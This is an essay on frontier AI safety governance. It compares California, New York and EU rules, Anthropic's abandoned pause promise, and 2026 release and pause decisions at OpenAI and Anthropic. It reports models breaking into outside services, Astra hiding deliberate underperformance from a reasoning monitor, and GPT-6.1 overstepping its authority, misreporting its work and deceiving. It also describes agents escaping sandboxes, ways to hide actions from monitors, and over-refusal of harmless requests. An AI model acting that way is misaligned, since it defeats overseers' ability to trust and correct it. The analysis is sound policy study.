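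SB 53 does deal with rivals' models indirectly. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in a similar form, but only if they can get it from "a source other than a foundation model". This covers information in a textbook, but not information available only from B's chatbot. So even if B's model gives the same help with pathogens, A can't use that fact to argue under this exclusion that its own help is harmless.

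SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the risk from their own models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Large developers must send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Staff who manage the most serious risks can report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, and the company may not punish them for it.

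The final version of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The Act copies much of California's law, including the definition that ignores information from other AI models. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million. After a disaster, a developer may argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm, but that doesn't permit it to lower its safeguards beforehand. A new state office can add reporting requirements, which could include making developers announce every use of an exception clause.

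New York's legislature went further, passing a bill that would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the governor's final text reduced developers' duties after pressure from the technology industry. The legislature's version might have stopped A's release regardless of A's own framework.

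The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. As Stelling and colleagues explain, developers can show they comply by signing a Code of Practice and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets its criteria. Under the Code, they go ahead with a model only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". This rule applies to the model's own risk and has no exception for careless rivals, so it is stricter for A than either state law. Its weakness is that developers largely write their own criteria for what is acceptable. A might try to define any risk no greater than B's as acceptable, and the AI Office would have to decide whether to challenge it.

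| Law | May a developer lower safeguards because of rivals? | What must it disclose? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only if its own framework allows it, but it can change the framework | The framework, changes with reasons, and a report for each new model; internal-use summaries go to the state | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | Much the same, with faster incident reports and a statement of ownership | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
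| EU AI Act and Code | The Code has no such exception, but developers help define acceptable risk | The framework and model reports to the AI Office, with public summaries where needed | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A developer can also separate its legal promises from its voluntary ones. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code. That document says that OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and it makes no exception for what rivals do. The Preparedness Framework does contain such an exception, but if OpenAI used it, the company would still have to satisfy the *Frontier Governance Framework*. If OpenAI broke a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, however, it might face no penalty under SB 53.

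These state laws punish developers for breaking their own rules, not for writing weak ones, so a company that makes a precise promise takes a greater legal risk than one that promises to act "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues say that even when a promise is precise, it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

### The promise to pause

Many people relied on Anthropic's commitment to pause even though no one could enforce it in court at the time, and some felt betrayed when the company dropped it in 2026. Mowshowitz collected much of the evidence. After Anthropic adopted its first policy, a critic complained that it didn't make clear when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic couldn't have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told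 him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, accused Anthropic and its staff of using the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary rules at a time when governments were more willing to consider strict ones. If he is right, Anthropic received something in return for its promise, because people took jobs or held back criticism, and lawmakers may have missed a good opportunity to adopt strict rules.

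Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepted part of this. He wrote that the first policy and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgement, including his own. He agreed that the policy played some role in recruitment, but thought it was meant to make regulation more likely by showing that such rules worked.

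Anthropic's defenders say the policy always allowed for changes. Hubinger later explained that he had been describing where the lines were, not claiming they would never move. Karnofsky says he always saw the first policy as a draft that would change a great deal, and that a voluntary pause was never one of his main aims. He has asked for more specific evidence of who promised what and who made important decisions because of those promises. He also says changing the policy took more than a year of hard work, so the company couldn't simply revise it at any time.

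The right to amend matters, but it doesn't settle the question. An employer that reserves the right to change its pension plan can still wrong a worker by cutting her pension if its managers spent years telling her it was safe. T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that if you knowingly lead someone to expect something of you, and you know they want that assurance, you must normally do it unless they release you. On that view, what Anthropic's staff led people to expect matters as well as the written terms. Even from those terms, a reader could expect Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, or to use its footnote about reckless rivals, without expecting it to remove the general duty to pause, as it did.

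Habryka's conversations and Thomas's admission are good evidence that critics and recruits heard a firm promise. The charge is harder to support for lawmakers, because it is less clear that they would have acted differently. Karnofsky saw almost no political appetite for slowing AI down, though California and New York later wrote the idea of a published safety framework into law. The promise may have helped to produce those laws even though Anthropic didn't keep it.

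### What a promise-breaker owes

Even Anthropic's critics rarely say that it should have paused merely because it had promised to. Habryka thinks that the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company to account, and these views are consistent. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross argued that someone who rightly breaks a promise because something else is more important must still make it up somehow to the person they promised.

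A Minnesota court reached a similar result in 1910. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Company*, a crew kept a ship tied to somebody else's dock during a violent storm. This saved the ship but damaged the dock. The court thought the crew had acted prudently but still made the shipowner pay for the damage.

A developer that breaks a promise owes early warning to the people who relied on it. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change in advance. But according to Thomas, many employees could follow discussion of something like the new policy from January 2025, more than a year before the public learned of it. Anthropic could have told outsiders sooner that the commitment was in doubt, so that recruits didn't accept jobs because of a promise it was already reconsidering.

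The developer should also admit that it broke a promise. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, denied that the company was making "any kind of U-turn". His denial makes it harder for people to know what the company's next commitment means. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to say that it "intends" to do things it can drop, rather than that it is "committed" to them.

How a developer should make amends for a broken promise depends on what people lost by relying on it. The developer could let employees who joined because of the promise leave with their equity and speak freely. It could give critics the evidence they stopped asking for once it made the promise. It owes lawmakers active support for a binding rule that requires what it had promised, even if that rule would slow its own launches.

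Karnofsky would like people to judge a revision on its merits, without assuming that loosening a commitment is bad in itself. This would make it easier for companies to correct mistakes. But people ask for a promise because they don't want to depend on the company's later view of the merits. If A may drop its rule about filters whenever its directors think this is best, the public can learn from the rule only what the directors currently think.

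If people punish Anthropic for breaking a promise but ignore the same conduct by companies that never made one, developers may learn not to make promises. Critics should therefore judge every developer's conduct by the same standard and treat a broken promise as an additional wrong.

Breaking its word would also harm A's own interests. In the assurance game, B does better by pausing only if it is more than two-thirds confident that A will pause too. Suppose B is 75% confident, and A then rewrites its safety policy just before a launch. If B's confidence falls to 60%, B will go ahead, and A will have lost a pause that both companies wanted. A would then have to offer something stronger than another promise, such as a contract that lets an independent auditor delay its next release.

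## Actual decisions tested against the conditions

A and B are invented, but OpenAI and Anthropic made several decisions in 2026 that were much like A's. For each, we can ask what the company knew about the danger, what its rivals were doing, which narrower options it had, who approved the decision and what the public learned. Neither company announced that it was using an exception clause, so the decisions are mostly evidence about what a developer can do without one.

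### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it suspected Astra was Critical. It released the model about four weeks later, on 3 September.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that staff told the model to break into a widely used web browser and supervised it without giving it any ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the browser's normal protections, and it took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target in its own tests, although Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges of the hardest type in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

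OpenAI gave the model the higher rating anyway. Karnofsky feared that the threat of a pause would distort judgements like this one, yet OpenAI reported the bad result quickly. But the rating required better safeguards and set no minimum delay, so OpenAI lost only weeks. Staff might find it harder to be honest about a rating that could stop the company for a year.

OpenAI justified releasing GPT-6 Astra by saying that the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". This is a claim that the risk is acceptable in itself, so it depends on how good the safeguards are. OpenAI did not base its case on what rivals were doing, although it had strong competitors. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026) notes that the company compared the model with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

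The evidence that Astra resists misuse by hackers is fairly good. OpenAI tested it, without its outer filters, on prompts that attacker models had written to trick earlier models into helping with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private companies then attacked Astra with its filters on. Unlike ordinary users, they could see which layer had blocked them, but they still found no bypass that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI's automated searches did find new tricks that got help with attacks, and the company added protections against them. Testers beat A's filters in two days, so those filters fall far short of this standard.

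The evidence about biology is weaker. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused. Some of its answers to the other 17.1% may have been harmless, but a developer worried about epidemics would want to know how many were harmful.

OpenAI's precautions against the model acting badly on its own are harder to judge. The company based a test on the Hugging Face break-in. The test gives a model a very hard hacking task, and the model can cheat by attacking the systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

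Astra is also much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at hiding what it is doing. In one test, OpenAI told both models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to conceal that they were doing so. A monitor that read the models' written reasoning caught nearly all the questions GPT-5.6 Sol failed on purpose, but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra covertly underperformed on purpose, the company would "likely be unable to catch it reliably".

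This is a serious problem for a decision that rests on test results, because a model that can fail tests unnoticed can also look less dangerous than it is. In OpenAI's defence, it mostly saw this behaviour when it had told the model to hide. In another test, monitors that could see the model's actions as well as its reasoning caught nearly all its sabotage attempts.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had limited time to test Astra. It found abilities that could help the model evade monitoring, but could not finish testing whether the model would succeed in doing so while working as an agent. OpenAI could have waited for those tests. Its main reasons for the release were to help people defend their software and to spread the benefits of AI, and it could still have done both after a few more weeks.

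OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended the launch, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. They used an internal report, of which only a summary is public, and nobody outside the company had to agree. Still, OpenAI told the public a great deal. Its *Safety overview* (2026) includes the drop in how well people can monitor the model among its seven main points, though a company that only wanted to sell the model would have had a reason to make this less prominent.

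### Releasing less than the whole model

A developer can narrow a release by offering fewer functions or by admitting fewer users. With Astra, OpenAI mainly offered fewer functions. In OpenAI's tests, the ordinary version completed 2.4% of requests to build a working demonstration of a software flaw. Under Daybreak Blue, a form of access for defenders OpenAI has vetted, the model completed 92%. At launch, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work. OpenAI could therefore sell Astra to customers such as accountants without giving them the same help with hacking.

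The ordinary version has the same underlying abilities, so the restriction works only as well as the filters and training that enforce it. This means A can't copy OpenAI's approach until its own filters work.

Anthropic instead gave Claude Mythos only to selected organisations. This resembles the earlier example in which A gives its model to 200 organisations that maintain vital software. It depends much less on filters, because a developer can check who the users are. A could do something similar now with a few hospitals and vaccine laboratories, provided that those organisations let nobody else use the model.

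Restricting outside access didn't reduce the dangers of internal use, since Anthropic's staff could use Mythos throughout. But both companies found an option between a full release and no release. A developer that says it must choose between a full release and a pause should explain why it can't do the same.

"Selected users" can also include far more people than the phrase suggests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a disclosure in the company's August 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic introduced filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access, and they had around 133 million exchanges with the models.

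These people were neither customers nor employees. Outside vendors had vetted them, so the danger was probably lower than with 50,000 anonymous users, but A concerns one novice in a very large crowd. A developer that plans a limited release has to count everyone with access to the model, including paid testers. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the mistake, which outsiders would have struggled to discover.

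### OpenAI's pauses in training

OpenAI paused parts of its training twice in 2026, each time after an incident. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the first pause came after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, along with four other services that the company did not name.

OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the work case by case to decide what could safely restart. It paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

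OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to its new, more secure systems first. This bears on the argument that a careful developer has to keep developing models to do safety research on its strongest ones. OpenAI could separate safety research from further development, even during a pause, and Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that it shifted resources towards safety.

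OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, did not immediately follow with a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in mid-August that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Both companies were preparing to go public, which gives a developer a strong reason to avoid bad news. Anthropic also paused some of its training that year, after the Mythos release. OpenAI did not make its pause conditional on other companies pausing.

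That is good evidence against the claim that a developer can't stop unless its rivals do. OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost its technical position because of the delay either. Patience reports that when Astra came out, it beat Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on most of the comparisons OpenAI published, though OpenAI chose those comparisons.

The second pause began in September, about three weeks after OpenAI had restarted its largest run. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and this time OpenAI stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

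OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to escape from its own systems. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the agents broke out of hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and passed messages between tasks that should have been isolated. One of the flaws they found was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and attackers could have used that flaw against many other companies' software. The pause therefore protected people outside OpenAI, a benefit that estimates of the downsides of pausing usually leave out.

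It is less clear that OpenAI had fixed enough to resume. The company said publicly that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Routes that are harder to exploit could still exist, and the models are getting better at difficult tasks. The new requirements OpenAI had met in August had not prevented the September incident.

Outsiders could not check the decision to resume training when OpenAI made it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) carries a Reuters report that OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had published weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness would have let agents hide hundreds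 of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

When a developer announces a pause publicly but decides privately when to end it, the pause is less useful to rivals than it could be. In September, OpenAI could have published its conditions for resuming, named someone outside the company to confirm that it had met them, and offered to wait longer if Anthropic and Google accepted the same conditions.

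### The model OpenAI shelved

At the end of September, while its training was still on hold, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra's planned October release. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks. But it did not meet the company's standard for staying within its authority or for telling users clearly what it had done, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Tests also found more deception than in the previous model.

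Anthropic launched a new model, Sonnet 5.5, on the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports, and OpenAI's annual developer conference was a day away. If a rival's launch always forced a developer to release its own model, OpenAI would have released GPT-6.1. There was no sign that Sonnet 5.5 had weaker safeguards, so OpenAI's exception clause would not have applied, but a company looking for an excuse could have cited the competition anyway.

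OpenAI also had selfish reasons to cancel. An agent that goes beyond its task and misreports its work is a bad product, and customers would have noticed. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. These reasons don't make the decision wrong, but they do make it easier than A's, because most of A's customers would never notice that its filters against pathogens were weak.

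The public learned less about GPT-6.1 Astra than about GPT-6 Astra. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the report does not name them. Other developers could have used that information to test their own models for the same faults. OpenAI lost a launch date but planned to keep the base model and train it further, so it kept most of what it had paid for.

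### What the pauses cost

There is very little evidence about how much money any of these decisions cost. OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no amount.

| Decision in 2026 | What stopped | What continued | Known commercial cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits Mythos, from February | Public access, for at least four months | Internal use, and use by selected organisations | Sales to everyone else; no figure known |
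| OpenAI's first pause, July to August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment, for two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | Smaller training runs, other research, customer products | "Great cost and delays"; no figure known |
| OpenAI delays Astra, August | Internal work below the new security standard, and the release | Work that met the standard | Several weeks of sales; no figure known |
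| OpenAI's second pause, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models, for 11 days | Sales and product launches | No figure known |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The October launch | Sales of GPT-6 Astra, and plans to train the base model further | No figure known |

OpenAI's customer business continued during both of its pauses. During the second, OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September, and a week later it described a line of always-on agents called dots. A company that can keep launching products during a pause loses much less than one that has to withdraw them.

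For this reason, the pauses are weak evidence of whether A could afford to wait four months. The cost of waiting probably doesn't rise in a straight line. Suppose A's large customers sign yearly contracts and hardly notice a three-week delay, but a fifth of them leave once B's model has been clearly better for a whole quarter. A would then lose almost no revenue in the first month of waiting but a great deal in the fourth. Multiplying the cost of an 11-day pause by eleven would badly underestimate the cost of a four-month delay.

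The pauses also followed incidents that made it risky for the developer to carry on. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI risked more break-ins, lawsuits and angry customers if it changed nothing. A has had no incident, and the people its model endangers are mostly not its customers, so the pressures that helped OpenAI stop would be weaker for A.

Safeguards continue to inconvenience users after a pause ends. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's protections may slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. In SecureBio's biology tests, Astra allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, compared with 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so a biologist with a harmless question is nearly five times as likely to be refused by Astra. OpenAI accepted a somewhat worse product to release a more dangerous model. This may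 be a more realistic picture of the drawbacks of caution than a pause is, because safeguards affect every customer a little every day.

Developers could easily supply better evidence of how much a delay hurts them. A developer could publish how many customers it lost during a delay and how many came back, perhaps waiting a year so that competitors couldn't exploit the figures. Until one does, claims that a pause would be ruinous or would do little harm are mostly guesses.

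### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any Risk Report in which an argument from marginal risk plays a major role, so such an argument ought to be visible in the reports. There is no clear evidence that it played a major role in either of the two reports the company published in 2026.

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) dealt first with the danger that a model might sabotage the company's work. It argued, among other things, that the company's models had no dangerous and coherent goals of their own. The company rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as very low. This argument is about absolute risk, and if it is right, the company has no need to mention competitors.

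In another part of the report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research in any field was also very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, even though METR, an outside reviewer, had also seen unpublished material. Anthropic had stated a reassuring conclusion with more confidence than its published argument justified, which is the mistake one would expect from a company judging its own models, though this doesn't mean that the risk was high.

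In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, according to The Next Web. It also disclosed Model 2, an internal model it had no plans to release. The public could not have learned of this model from the products on sale, so the reports do provide some information about internal deployment.

The August report also bears on Anthropic's promises to delay, which could start to apply if AI progress reached about double its expected rate. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that Claude was writing a large majority of the code it merged and that this had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. That is a slightly different measure from the one in the promises, but whether Anthropic is obliged to delay may soon depend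 on its own estimate of how fast it is progressing, and the company has an obvious interest in the result.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz is glad that the August report covers both the absolute risk of Anthropic's models and the marginal risk they add to that from other companies' models. Anthropic relied on marginal risk, rather than just reporting it, only if the absolute risk was too high to accept and the comparison with other companies changed the decision. A company can go from reporting marginal risk to relying on it without noticing, especially in a long report that discusses several kinds of danger. The simplest protection would be a sentence for each danger stating whether the company would make the same decision if it had no competitors.

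The Trust could also have requested an external review of the August Risk Report, a power Anthropic gave it in April 2026, but Mowshowitz notes that it did not. That seems like a mistake, because METR had found a gap in the February argument, Anthropic had just raised its estimate of the danger, and the filters that everyone assumed were running had been off for 50,000 people. The August report also described the company's models only up to 15 July, a month before it came out, so a reviewer could have started by asking what had changed since then.
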